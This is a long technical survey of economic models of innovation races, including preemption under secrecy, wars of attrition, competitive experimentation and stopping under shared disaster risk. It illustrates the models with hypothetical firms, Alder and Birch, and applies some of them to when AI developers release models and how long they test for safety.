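In the example's public race, neither company lets the other release alone, so they always release together and each has an even chance of counting as first. Suppose Alder's innovation is worth x and its next improvement would end the race. If Alder waits, it can expect only half of x + 1 when that improvement comes, even if Birch doesn't end the race before then. That is worth (x + 1)/2.2 today, which is less than x once x exceeds 0.83, so Alder would rather release at once. The public race therefore ends no later than when either innovation is worth more than 0.83. With secrecy, neither company releases an innovation worth less than 0.91, and early on both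 wait for one worth far more.

Hopenhayn and Squintani also compare competing firms with a team that pools its information and maximises joint profit. The team has no rival to preempt it, so in the example it would never release an innovation worth less than 10, because until then further work adds more value than the delay costs. If the loser's payoff does not depend on the quality of the winner's innovation, they prove that competing firms release too early for their joint profit at every stage of the race. If it does, they prove this only for the late stages, and early in the race the firms may release earlier or later than the team would.

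Where the result holds for the whole race, secrecy brings rivals closer to what they would do as a team, which is good for the companies but not necessarily for anyone else. Hopenhayn and Squintani apply their model to market entry and conclude that secrecy probably harms consumers, because they get new products later. Their model doesn't include danger to third parties. An AI developer could use the extra time to find flaws in its model, which could benefit the public, but it could also use it to add capabilities.

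A higher running cost lowers the threshold for release, so expensive computing would lead to earlier releases. A higher cost of launching the product raises the threshold. Stronger patent rights can have either effect, because they make both today's innovation and future improvements more valuable. If research is expensive compared with launching, stronger patent rights lead firms to wait.

The evidence for the model is thin. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that industrial espionage, by making progress less secret, may help explain why firms have patented more since the mid-1980s. They don't test this, and they acknowledge that a change in patent law is another explanation.

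### When waiting means testing

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, a developer always knows what its innovation is worth, and waiting improves the innovation. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, two players instead use the time to test whether a technology works at all. Each knows that the other exists but can't see its test results or its decision to launch or give up, so neither learns anything from the other.

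The model assumes that tests expose a bad technology faster than they prove a good one, so a lack of news makes it more likely that the technology is good. Suppose tests would expose a bad technology at a rate of 0.3 a month and prove a good one at a rate of 0.1 a month. After five months without news, the odds that the technology is good have risen by a factor of e^((0.3 − 0.1) × 5), or about 2.7. A player that initially thought the technology had a 50% chance of being good would now put that chance at 73%.

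A player with no rival would test until its belief reached a fixed cutoff, then act. With a rival, acting at a predictable time would give the other player a reason to act first. If the players start fairly doubtful, they test for a while and then launch at random times. If they are more optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which they choose at random between launching and giving up, without testing. If they are more pessimistic, one player may give up immediately and leave the testing to the other.

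The optimistic equilibrium exists even if tests are free, because a rival may launch first while a developer is testing. If being first is worth $10 million more than being second, and the rival has a 5% chance of launching each month, a month of testing has an expected cost of about $500,000.

Secrecy seems to have the opposite effect here from the one in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model. According to *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, players test less because they cannot see whether the rival has already launched. If launches were visible, a player that had seen none would know it could still be first. The effect of secrecy alone is uncertain, because this comparison is with related models that differ in other ways, and in some of them a player can also learn from its rival's exit.

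For AI developers, hiding progress is different from hiding a decision to release a model. If one developer, Alder, fears that its rival Birch has already set a launch date, Alder may cut its own testing short even though no rival product has appeared.

### Premature release and free-riding

Recent models of AI release add public harm as a factor but largely leave out secrecy. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, assume that two firms start with the same knowledge of the risks. Each can release its model in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. Testing gives imperfect evidence of whether the model is safe, whereas release shows everyone whether it is. A firm can withdraw an unsafe model after the first period to prevent further harm, but it pays for only part of the harm already done.

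Choi and colleagues compare competing firms with a cooperating pair that maximises joint profit. They assume that early release in itself loses money once expected liability is counted. In the first case they consider, tests are perfect, so the firms learn nothing from releasing early that they wouldn't learn from testing, and a cooperating pair would wait. Competing firms may still release early to get a head start.

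They find that this race to the bottom is more likely when the two technologies are similar. A head start matters only if both models turn out to be safe. If only one is safe, its owner has the market to itself in the second period anyway. Suppose each model has an 80% chance of being safe, a head start is worth 10 if both are safe, and releasing early costs 7. If the risks are independent, both models are safe 64% of the time, so a head start is worth 6.4 on average and a firm will wait if its rival does. If the models share the same flaws, both are safe 80% of the time, so a head start is worth 8 on average and the firm will release early.

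Similarity also gives each firm a reason to wait. If the models are alike, Alder will learn from Birch's release whether its own model is safe, without bearing any of the liability for that release. When tests are poor, each firm may therefore hope the other goes first. In some cases, joint profit would be highest if both released early, but only one or neither does.

For a given first-mover advantage, the problem depends on how likely a model is to be unsafe. If the chance is low, firms release too early. If it is higher, they free-ride, and if it is higher still, even cooperating firms would wait. There can also be two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both rush because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the second a race driven by the fear of missing out. It can arise when a firm's own tests are more informative than its rival's experience, because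 the firm would then lose customers and learn little by letting the rival go first.

Free-riding hurts the firms, but it doesn't always hurt society. When a disaster would do great public harm, Choi and colleagues find that it is usually best for neither firm to release early. In the monopoly version of their model, the firm's incentives match society's if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefits. For example, a firm that captures a fifth of the total benefit should be liable for a fifth of the harm. With two firms this rule is not enough, because each still wants to be first.

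All of this depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe model. A developer cannot recall a model whose weights others have downloaded, and rivals cannot learn from the first failure if no one can recover from it.

### Safety externalities with known progress

Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), labelled "preliminary and incomplete", applies the 1985 benchmark more directly. In it, two firms' AI models improve at a known rate and become less harmful as they improve. Neither firm has private information. The first to release gets more than half the market, and neither firm pays for harm to the public.

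Qi finds that developers release too early for two reasons. Even a monopolist would ignore the harm to others, and competition moves the release date earlier still. Release comes earlier when the first mover's share is larger.

These conclusions are plausible, but one supporting result is not. Qi states that both firms release together on the date when leading and following are worth the same. But they would then have to split the market equally, so each would get half instead of the first mover's two-thirds and earn 25% less than it could by waiting and following. In equilibrium one firm should therefore wait, as the follower does in Qi's own worked example.

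A minimum quality standard can work because no firm can then undercut its rival with a model that fails the standard. But Qi claims that a compulsory wait between announcing a finished model and releasing it would backfire. With a three-month wait, firms would announce three months earlier, and the public would get worse models.

The paper's payoffs do not appear to support this. A wait of length Δ multiplies the leader's and the follower's payoffs by the same discount factor, e^(−rΔ), so the date at which leading and following are equally attractive does not change. Each firm would announce its model when it would otherwise have released it, and the same models would reach the public later. Such a rule might still backfire for reasons outside the model, for example if developers stopped fixing flaws once a review began.

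### Does a shared disaster deter the first mover?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a bolder claim: the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the incentive to move first. His players are two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. They have no private signals. Both know the value V of the technology, the chance π that it is safe, the cost D of a disaster to each of them and the investment I. If the follower gets a share S of the benefits, the payoffs are

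leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Leading is better than following whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S) × π). With an investment of 20, an 80% chance of safety and nothing for the follower, that threshold is 25, whatever D is. But when D is 100, deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 50, and when D is 1,000, only if V is above 275. The range between the two thresholds widens as D increases, and Tan calls it the "suicide region" because players in it deploy although they expect to lose by it.

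The subtraction is correct, but it compares deploying with letting the rival deploy at that moment instead. A third outcome might be possible, in which neither player deploys. Suppose V is 40 and D is 100. Leading is then worth −8, following is worth −20, and neither player deploying is worth 0. Alder should go first if it is certain that Birch will deploy, but hold back if it expects Birch to hold back. Both racing and mutual restraint are therefore equilibria when the players decide only once.

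The size of the disaster determines whether restraint is possible. If D were 10 instead of 100, deploying would be worth +10, and Alder would deploy even if Birch held back. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the first mover's advantage. He replies that their model describes the situation before a race begins, whereas his own assumes the rival accelerates. His assumption therefore excludes the cooperation that a large shared harm could sustain.

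Tan's argument is stronger if both players expect deployment to become worthwhile eventually. Each then has a reason to deploy just before that date, and as each tries to deploy before the other, they can end up back in the suicide region. Deploying an instant earlier barely changes the risk of disaster, so D doesn't affect the decision.

That reasoning requires each player to see its rival well enough to move just ahead of it. If the rival's progress is hidden, a player has to choose how many more months to spend on safety, and the size of the disaster matters again. Take Tan's payoffs with V at 100, no investment cost, no discounting and nothing for the follower. Let the chance of safety at date t be 1 − e^(−0.1t), the form that Tan uses, and let the unseen rival have a constant deployment hazard of 0.15. Alder's best date is then

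10 × ln(1 + (2/3) × (1 + D/100)).

This gives a date of 5.1 if D is zero, 8.5 if D is 100 and 21 if D is 1,000. In a visible race with the same payoffs, leading would beat following almost from the start, whatever D is. As in the earlier example, these dates are best replies to an assumed rival, not an equilibrium, but they show that the cancellation fails under ordinary uncertainty about when a rival will move.

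The disaster term also returns if the players differ in safety. In the example with an investment of 20 and D at 100, if a player rates its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%, its threshold for leading falls from 25 to 12.5. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". A developer that greatly fears a disaster may therefore hurry because it trusts itself more than its rival. If the player in the example instead rated its rival's chance of safety at 90%, its threshold would rise to 37.5.

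Tan proposes two remedies that treat leaders and followers differently. The first, a penalty on the leader alone, does not cancel out, but it would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to make the leader act in both players' interests. Tan accepts that no one could post that much as security against a global catastrophe. The second, sharing the benefits, lowers the reward for being first. In the example, giving the follower a quarter of the benefits doubles the threshold from 25 to 50.

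He also argues that verifying rivals' progress would slow the race while they are far from being able to deploy, then set off a rush to deploy when one gets close. His equations cannot establish this because they include no hidden information. Hopenhayn and Squintani's comparison supports the second claim, since rivals in it release sooner when they can see each other's progress. The first claim depends on a developer learning that its rival is far behind and trusting that information long enough to finish its safety work.

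## Dropping-out models: changing costs and what a rival's persistence reveals

In the basic war of attrition, two companies each want the other to quit first, and together they spend as much as the prize is worth. Private information can halve that waste, because a company that values the prize less quits sooner. But it can also prolong a hopeless project if each company takes the other's persistence as a sign that the project is promising.

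### The basic contest

Suppose Alder and Birch each spend $2 billion a quarter to compete for a market that will support only one of them. The market is worth $10 billion to the company that stays, and the one that quits gets nothing. (If a developer can keep selling its existing models after it stops, only the extra value of winning counts as the prize.)

As in Levin's example, each company quits at random at the rate that keeps its rival indifferent. That rate is

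c/V = 2/10 = 0.2 per quarter,

where V is the prize and c is each company's cost per quarter. The contest lasts V/(2c), or 2.5 quarters, on average, and joint spending averages V, the full $10 billion.

Half of these contests end within 1.7 quarters, but one in five lasts more than a year, by which time the two companies have together spent over $16 billion on a $10 billion prize. Neither has miscalculated, because the companies can't recover what they have spent, and staying for another quarter is as good a bet as it was at the start. Total spending doesn't depend on the cost per quarter, so cheaper computing would prolong the contest without reducing what the companies spend.

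This is one of many equilibria. Gieczewski (2023) explains in *Evolving Wars of Attrition* that one company may quit at the very start with some probability p and that, if it stays, both then quit at the usual rates. Joint spending averages (1 − p) × V, so the theory allows any average from zero to the whole prize. If Alder quits at once half the time, the companies spend $5 billion on average, Birch expects to gain $5 billion and Alder expects to gain nothing.

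### When each company's valuation is private

Now suppose each company knows what the market is worth to itself but not what it is worth to its rival. Each valuation is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and staying costs each company 1 per unit of time. In the symmetric equilibrium, a company with valuation v quits at date t(v), which is later for higher valuations.

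If Birch is still there when Alder's planned date arrives, Birch's valuation must lie between v and 1. Suppose Alder waits a little longer, until the date at which a company with valuation v + dv would quit. This costs t′(v) × dv, and Birch quits in the meantime with probability dv/(1 − v), leaving Alder a prize worth v. The cost and the gain balance when

t′(v) = v/(1 − v), which gives t(v) = −v − ln(1 − v).

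A company with a valuation of 0.5 quits at date 0.19. A company with a valuation of 0.9 is prepared to stay until date 1.40, though it expects to win long before then. The contest ends when the company with the lower valuation quits, at date 1/6 on average, so joint spending averages 1/3. The winner's valuation averages 2/3, so half the value of the prize is lost. All of it is lost when both companies know that the prize is worth the same to each.

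Secrecy leaves the companies with some expected gain because the rival's quitting rate makes only a company about to quit indifferent between quitting and waiting. A company with a higher valuation still gains by waiting, and its rival can't tell that its valuation is higher and hold out against it.

Whether disclosing their valuations would help the companies depends on which equilibrium followed. If they then quit at random times, their joint spending would rise to 0.41 on average. The winner's average valuation would also fall to 0.41, because the company that values the market less would win more often, so spending would use up all the gains. If the company with the lower valuation quit at once instead, they would spend nothing and keep the winner's full valuation, which averages 2/3.

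Hiding the decision to quit does not change average spending in this example. Suppose each company must fix its quitting date in advance and spend until then, because it cannot see whether its rival has left. A company with valuation v then stays until v²/2, and joint spending again averages 1/3. The companies plan shorter stays because they know they may keep spending after their rival has left. Average spending is exactly equal in the two cases only if the companies look alike at the start, and the comparison leaves out any danger to others from development that continues after the rival has quit.

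### When one company looks weaker

When companies differ and both know it, theorists need an extra assumption to rule out the odd equilibria in which the weaker company usually or always wins.

Levin's small chance that a company will never quit is one such assumption. Suppose the market is worth $10 billion to Alder and $8 billion to Birch, and each still spends $2 billion a quarter. To keep Birch indifferent, Alder must quit at a rate of 25% a quarter, while Birch must quit at 20%. Each quarter that Alder stays is therefore stronger evidence that it is one of the companies that never quit. In equilibrium, both must become certain of each other's stubbornness at the same moment, so Birch has to make up the difference by sometimes quitting at the start. If ε is each company's chance of being stubborn, Birch quits immediately with probability

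1 − ε^(1 − 8/10).

This is 37% if ε is 10%, 60% if ε is 1% and 94% if ε is one in a million. The reasoning comes from a 2000 model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, which Gieczewski compares with his own. The result depends on who might be stubborn. If only Birch had any chance of never quitting, however small, Alder would have to quit at once.

Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, combined this idea with private valuations. In his model, the companies' valuations come from different distributions, so one company looks weaker before the contest starts but may value the prize more. He found that the company that looks weaker almost always quits immediately, whatever its true valuation. Suppose the valuations follow exponential distributions, with an average of 10 for Alder and 8 for Birch. Birch would value the market more than Alder does 44% of the time, yet it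 would almost always quit immediately.

Myatt reached this result in three ways. The first was the small chance that a company never quits. The second was a distant time limit after which the winner is picked at random. The third was a small extra cost to the winner for having planned a longer stay, which can represent the chance that a company fails to notice its rival's exit and keeps spending until its own planned date. Each makes it costly to threaten to fight forever, which rules out equilibria in which the weaker-looking company makes that threat.

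The weaker-looking company exits instantly only if the chance of stubbornness is very small. If the chance is larger, that company leaves quickly but not immediately, and companies that look almost equal still fight. If the result holds, the companies spend little on the contest itself, but the wrong one may win, and both have a reason to spend money on looking determined. Myatt concludes that the standard war of attrition cannot by itself explain why real contests last so long.

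### When costs change in public

A contest can also last because conditions may improve. In Gieczewski's model, both companies see a state θ that changes at random. A higher θ raises Alder's costs and lowers Birch's, as a shift in market share might during a price war. The companies have no private information, but they don't know how θ will change next.

In the model's only equilibrium, Alder quits when θ rises above one threshold, Birch quits when θ falls below a lower one, and both keep fighting in between. At extreme values of θ, the favoured company makes money even while the contest continues, so it will never quit and the other should leave at once. At less extreme values, each company's decision depends on when it expects the other to quit.

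To see why there can't be a second equilibrium, suppose Birch became readier to quit and Alder held out longer in response. Alder would now be staying in when its costs are higher, so it would raise its threshold by less than Birch had moved its own. The same is true of Birch's responses to Alder. The adjustments shrink at every step, so only one pair of thresholds is consistent with both companies' best replies.

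If θ has no tendency to drift up or down and the companies don't discount the future, the thresholds θ_A and θ_B satisfy

(2/σ²) × ∫ (λ − θ_B) × c_A(λ) dλ = V,

where the integral runs from θ_B to θ_A, c_A is Alder's cost and σ² measures how fast θ moves. A matching equation holds for Birch.

In the earlier example, suppose Alder's cost is 2 + θ and Birch's is 2 − θ, in billions of dollars a quarter, and θ typically moves by about 0.5 in a quarter. Each company then quits when its own cost reaches about $2.54 billion. If their costs start equal, the contest lasts 1.15 quarters on average and costs the companies a combined $4.6 billion, less than half the cost of the random equilibrium. If Alder starts with a cost of 2.25 and Birch with 1.75, Alder wins 27% of the time. In the random equilibrium with those costs fixed, Alder, which has the higher cost, would win 56% of the time.

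As θ moves more slowly, the contest approaches one with fixed costs. In that limit, a company with higher costs quits at once. Two equal companies still fight, but they use up only half the prize on average. Gieczewski suggests using this limit to choose among the many equilibria of the basic contest.

Whether disclosure would end the fight also depends on why the companies are fighting. In models with stubborn companies, staying is a costly way to look determined, so leaked accounts could settle the contest immediately. In Gieczewski's model, neither company knows anything the other doesn't, and both stay because their luck may change, so seeing a rival's accounts would make no difference.

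The two explanations imply different distributions of contest length. Random quitting at a constant rate makes very short contests the most common. When quitting depends on a changing state θ, contests rarely end at the start because θ needs time to reach a threshold, and the most likely length is intermediate.

Gieczewski also lets companies give up part of the prize and fight over the rest. A concession helps the company making it only if it weakens the rival's reason to fight more than it weakens the company's own. Dividing a market might do this, though dividing a pot of money would not. If Birch cares mainly about business customers and Alder about consumers, Alder could give up the business market and leave Birch with little reason to fight over the consumer market.

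His proof of a single equilibrium requires that θ not tend to return to the middle. This condition may not hold in AI, where a developer that falls behind can copy methods the leader has already shown to work. If leads tend to shrink, a company that is losing ground has more reason to keep competing, and there may again be several equilibria.

### When conditions worsen for both

A fall in demand, by contrast, hurts both companies. For this case, George Georgiadis, Youngsoo Kim and H. Dharma Kwon concluded in 2022 that firms that differ even slightly never fight a war of attrition, because everyone knows in advance which one will leave first. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2023), in *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, showed that this conclusion was too strong, because firms can also randomise when they leave at particular levels of demand, which the earlier analysis had left out.

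Suppose Alder and Birch earn equal profits, which move at random with no trend and a volatility of about 32% a year. Each company's profit would double if the other left, and the interest rate is 10%. Alder could sell its assets for $100 million and Birch could sell its own for $90 million. If neither expected the other to leave, Alder would sell up when annual profit fell to $5 million and Birch when it fell to $4.5 million. (Both would accept less than the interest on the sale price, because profits may recover.)

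In the simplest equilibrium, Alder sells when profit falls to $5 million, and Birch, which has less to gain from selling, takes the market. Solving the conditions that Décamps and colleagues derive gives a second equilibrium. In this one, Birch may sell when profit is at $4.5 million, and is more likely to do so the longer profit hovers around that level. Alder holds on below $5 million, hoping Birch will leave, and sells for certain only if profit falls to about $3.2 million.

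As profit drops from $4.5 million to $3.2 million, Alder's value falls from $109 million to $100 million. Birch's value rises from $90 million to $95 million even though its profits are shrinking, because Alder is getting closer to leaving. Décamps and colleagues propose testing the theory by looking for this opposite movement in share prices. The movement distinguishes their equilibrium from the one usually studied for identical firms, in which both firms are worth exactly their sale value while they fight.

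The model shows that unequal companies can waste money on a contest even if neither hides anything, but it doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur, so it cannot show how much fighting to expect. *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2024) adds an example in which every equilibrium of this kind involves some randomising. Gieczewski finds that there is again a single equilibrium if demand and market share both change, and that either company may then quit first.

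### If each company saw a different signal

In both models, the companies see the same state. AI developers are more likely to each have their own imperfect evidence, such as sales figures and research results. A developer then could not work out exactly when its rival would quit, and it would learn something from seeing the rival stay.

What it learned would depend on whether the state favours one company over the other or affects both alike. Suppose Alder thinks there is an even chance that customers are moving towards Birch. If they are, Birch has a 10% chance of quitting this quarter, and if they are moving towards Alder, Birch has a 40% chance. Birch stays. The probability that customers are moving towards Birch rises to

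0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%,

so Alder has more reason to quit. Now keep the same numbers but let the question be whether the whole market is growing. Birch's decision to stay then raises the probability of growth from 50% to 60%, and Alder has more reason to stay. The more each company relies on the other's persistence in this second case, the longer both may remain in a market that is shrinking.

A company might also stay longer than its own evidence justifies to mislead its rival. A full solution would have to combine these inferences with a state that keeps changing, so neither Gieczewski's thresholds nor those of Décamps and colleagues would apply directly.

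### When a rival's persistence looks like good news

*Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) solves a case in which the state stays fixed. Two firms pursue the same invention, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Neither knows how promising the project is, but each receives a private signal before the race begins. After that, each sees only whether anyone has succeeded and whether its rival is still in the race. A firm that quits cannot return.

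Both firms become more pessimistic with every month that passes without success. Each should continue as long as the prize, multiplied by its expected chance of success per month, exceeds its monthly cost. A firm's estimate of that chance depends partly on what it believes about the other firm's signal.

While Birch stays in the race, Alder knows only that Birch's signal was good enough to keep it there this long, so Alder has to average over all such signals. If Birch quits, Alder can infer Birch's exact signal from the date, and it is the worst one Alder still thought possible. Alder's confidence drops suddenly. If Alder was already close to quitting, it leaves at once and regrets not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one that most overestimated the item's value.

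An example based on their formulas shows the size of the effect. Suppose each company's private signal is the number of months it took to get a first result in a trial, so a short trial is good news. The chance of success per month averages 10% before the trials, and each company's monthly cost is 5% of the prize. If the companies shared their results, their estimate of that chance would be

3 / (10 + months of both trials + months both companies have since spent without success).

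Both would quit when this fell to 5%. If the results are private, the equilibrium dates differ. The table assumes that Alder's trial took 10 months.

| Length of Birch's trial | Quitting dates with private results | Quitting dates with shared results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Both at 17.8 months | Both at 15.0 months |
| 20 months | Both at 11.1 months | Both at 10.0 months |
| 35 months | Birch at 1.8 months, Alder at 3.2 | Both at 2.5 months |

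In the first two rows, each company overestimates its rival's signal and stays too long. In the second row, Alder had planned to stay for 17.8 months but follows Birch out immediately. In the third row, Birch quits too early because it doesn't know how good Alder's result was. Moscarini and Squintani call this the quitter's curse. Alder does the remaining work alone, so the work still totals five company-months but takes longer.

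Total research can also be too low if the company with lower costs has the worse signal. Suppose Birch's monthly cost is only 4.5% of the prize, and its trial took 43 months while Alder's took 2. With private results, Birch gives up after 0.8 months and Alder after 4.2, for a total of 5 company-months. With shared results, Alder would quit after 2.5 months and Birch after 9.2, for a total of 11.7. If delay cost nothing, the totals with shared results would also maximise joint profit. Private information can therefore make spending higher or lower than the efficient level.

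This differs from a war of attrition, where a firm wins the prize when its rival exits, and a rival that stays is bad news because it probably values the prize more and will win. In Moscarini and Squintani's race, the prize comes from a discovery, and a rival that stays makes the discovery seem more likely. They conclude that firms are willing to hold out much longer than they would in a war of attrition.

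They also propose a test for private information. If firms with different costs had the same evidence, they would quit at different times, so nearly simultaneous exits suggest each was relying on the others' apparent confidence. Their example is the "fifth generation" computing projects that Japan, the United States, Britain and a European programme began in the 1980s and abandoned around the start of the 1990s. But the test assumes public evidence builds up gradually. A clear public failure or a cheaper competing technology could also make every team quit at once.

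These inferences require each company to see the other leave. Moscarini and Squintani defend this assumption for firms that close their facilities and dismiss their researchers, but acknowledge that competitors are unlikely to notice a temporary suspension. If Birch could pause unseen, Alder could not draw encouragement from Birch's apparent persistence. Alder would also miss the sudden bad news that Birch had stopped, which should make it reconsider.

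*The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* models two firms that can each choose between a risky project, which may be a dead end, and a safe one. A firm that finds a dead end keeps quiet, so its rival may waste money finding it again. Firms also abandon the risky project too early. In the model, a scheme of incentives for firms to promptly disclose their actions and findings restores efficiency.

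A company becomes less cautious about continuing research when its rival has not quit, but the same kind of inference makes it more cautious about releasing a product when its rival has not released one. In *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021), two players receive separate signals about a risky project, and each wants to invest before the other. A player that can still be first must consider that its rival may have held back because of bad news. It therefore waits for more evidence of its own, and investment comes later when signals are private.

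### When progress itself is hidden

In the models so far, companies have private information about costs, valuations or prospects. In *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026), the results of their work are private instead. Players pay for one random attempt at a time, can stop at any time and cannot see their rivals' results or whether their rivals have stopped. The best accepted result wins a fixed prize. One motivating example is AI laboratories tuning model designs, though Ozdenoren and Erkurt note that a laboratory's earnings also depend on how good its model is, and that more than one laboratory can profit.

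Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 10 and each attempt costs 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, both accept any result above the same cutoff. A result exactly at the cutoff would lose to anything the rival might accept, so it is worth nothing. Since a company at the cutoff is indifferent between stopping and continuing, continuing must be worth nothing too. If an attempt clears the cutoff with probability p, the company then wins half the time, so an attempt earns 10 × p/2 on average. This equals its cost when p is 0.2. With N companies, a prize of W and a cost of c per attempt, the general formula is

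p = N × c / W.

Each of the two companies makes five attempts on average, and together they spend 10, the whole prize. With four companies, p is 0.4 and each makes 2.5 attempts on average, but the total is again 10. Adding competitors makes each company settle for a worse result without reducing total spending. The distribution of results affects how good the winner is, but not how much the companies spend.

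Limiting the number of attempts leaves the companies some profit. If each of the two companies can make at most two attempts and submit the better one, they spend about 3.3 in total. But the winning result is on average better than only 79% of attempts, compared with 93% when attempts are unlimited. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that when attempts are limited and each costs little, adding a competitor can make each company more selective, although the effect reverses in a large enough field.

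These results don't show that secrecy causes the waste. Suppose Birch could see Alder's final result before starting its own search. To keep Birch out, Alder would need a result in the top 10%, which takes ten attempts on average and costs as much as the prize is worth. Alder would therefore do equally well, on average, by staying out. If it searched, spending would still average 10. If it stayed out, Birch could win with a single attempt at a cost of 1, but the winning result would be no better than average.

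Ozdenoren and Erkurt contrast their model with a 2013 contest by Christian Seel and Philipp Strack, in which each player's progress moves up and down at random and only that player sees it. Suppose two companies each start with a score of 10, and continuing costs nothing. Each score is as likely to rise as to fall, and a company whose score reaches zero is out. The company with the higher final score wins.

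If Birch stopped immediately at 10, Alder could continue until its score reached either 10.1 or zero, and would win 99% of the time, even though further work leaves its average score unchanged. In equilibrium both companies gamble, and each one's final score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20. Each extra point then adds the same amount to the chance of winning, so neither company can gain by taking more or less risk. Larger swings in progress end the contest sooner but don't change this distribution.

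A company still has an incentive to gamble even if continued work slightly lowers its average score. Against a rival that stopped at 10, it would accept a slightly lower expected score, and a small risk of losing everything, for a very good chance of finishing just ahead.

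## Stopping under shared disaster risk when news of a rival arrives late

Staying too long in the contests above wastes money, but in *Racing to Ruin* it can also destroy both companies. Each would stop if it knew that the other had stopped, so the outcome depends on how fast news of a stop reaches the other company and on whether each expects the other to respond to that news.

### Profits and danger

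In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies advance at the same fixed speed until they stop for good, so the level of Alder's technology is the time Alder has spent developing it. Alder's profit rises with its own technology and falls with Birch's.

The hazard of a shared disaster never falls as the frontier advances. One way to picture the danger is that the disaster happens when technology reaches some unknown level. Only advances to new levels are then dangerous, so the danger lasts until both companies have stopped.

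Suppose Birch has already stopped, and another month of work would permanently raise Alder's profit by 2% but carry a 1% chance of disaster. Alder should continue, because it would gain 2% of the value of its future profits against an expected loss of 1%. It should stop when the monthly chance of disaster exceeds the monthly percentage gain in profit. The discount rate doesn't affect this decision, because it changes the value of the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

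### A floor and a ceiling when stops are visible

With perfect monitoring, each company sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the frontier then ends up between two levels. The lower level is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a company whose rival never advanced beyond its starting point. The upper level is where a company would stop if it always assumed that its rival, so far level with it, would advance no further. That assumption makes the company too optimistic about getting ahead, so it goes further than the monopolist.

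In one of their examples, a company's market share depends on its lead. While the two companies are level, progress raises a company's profit at a rate of 0.8 a year, of which 0.5 comes from taking the rival's share. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half each year, reaching 0.8 at the ceiling of 3.5 years. A company whose rival made no progress would stop after 1.9 years, because it would already have 87% of the market and little left to take. The hazards in this example are extreme, but it shows how rivalry pushes the ceiling above the floor.

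Neither company passes the ceiling. Suppose both reach it and Alder stops. Birch sees this at once and stops too, because it would lose by going on even with Alder standing still. Alder therefore knows that stopping will end the danger. If Alder went on instead, it would do worse than by stopping, even in the best case, where Birch stands still.

The floor holds because the last company to stop has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a company's own progress. The companies can stop at the same moment only at the ceiling. Below it, they stop at different times, because each would rather let the other stop and then work a little longer to get ahead.

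In the release-timing models, seeing a rival's progress can eliminate all the gains from waiting, but here seeing a rival stop limits the damage. Near the ceiling, each company wants to match the other's stop rather than beat it.

### When news of a stop is slow

Now suppose news of a stop arrives at a constant rate w, so the average lag is 1/w. The news is always true, but it doesn't include when the rival stopped. If Alder stops, Birch keeps going until the news arrives. In the meantime, Birch takes Alder's customers, and the danger continues.

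Fudenberg and Koh solve a case in which Alder's progress raises its profit at a constant rate α and Birch's progress lowers it at a constant rate β. The hazard λ is also constant and exceeds α, so with perfect monitoring both companies would stop immediately. If Alder's current profit is 1 and the discount rate is r, three outcomes are easy to value:

- If both race forever, profit grows at α − β until disaster, which is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β).
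- If Alder stops and Birch never notices, profit shrinks at β until disaster, which is worth 1/(r + λ + β).
- If both stop now, profit stays at 1 forever, which is worth 1/r.

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, racing forever is worth 1.18, stopping unnoticed is worth 0.74, and stopping together is worth 10.

If Alder stops and Birch may hear of it, Alder earns its shrinking profit and also has a chance at rate w of a safe future, worth 1/r times its profit at that moment. Stopping first is therefore worth

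(1 + w/r) / (r + w + λ + β).

This equals the value of racing forever when w is rα/(λ − α + β), or 1/15 with these numbers. If news arrives at that rate or more slowly, neither company gains by stopping if the other will keep racing until it hears of the stop. Racing forever is then an equilibrium in which disaster is certain, although both companies would be more than eight times better off if they stopped together. Stopping together at once is also an equilibrium, so slow news makes perpetual racing possible but not inevitable.

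This happens only if the news is very slow. If time is measured in years, the disaster arrives after one year on average and the news after 15 years. Alder would stop first if Birch had more than a one-in-16 chance of hearing about the stop before the disaster, because a joint stop is worth much more than racing.

The lag needed to make perpetual racing an equilibrium is longer when racing is less dangerous. Suppose the hazard is 6% a year, a company's own progress raises its profit by 5% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 2.5%. With the same discount rate, racing forever is worth 7.4, an unnoticed stop 5.4 and a joint stop still 10. Perpetual racing is now an equilibrium if the average lag is seven years or more. An AI company still probably couldn't keep a stop secret for that long.

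Fudenberg and Koh require r to exceed α − β in this example. The original numbers violate that condition, but this doesn't seem to matter because the hazard is high enough to keep all the values finite. The 6% example satisfies the condition. MIT Economics' *Working Papers* lists later revisions of both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, so such details may change.

### Why companies overshoot even when news is fast

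If news arrives faster than the threshold rate in the constant-hazard case, both companies eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would like the other to stop first, as in a war of attrition, because the first to stop loses customers to its rival until the rival hears the news.

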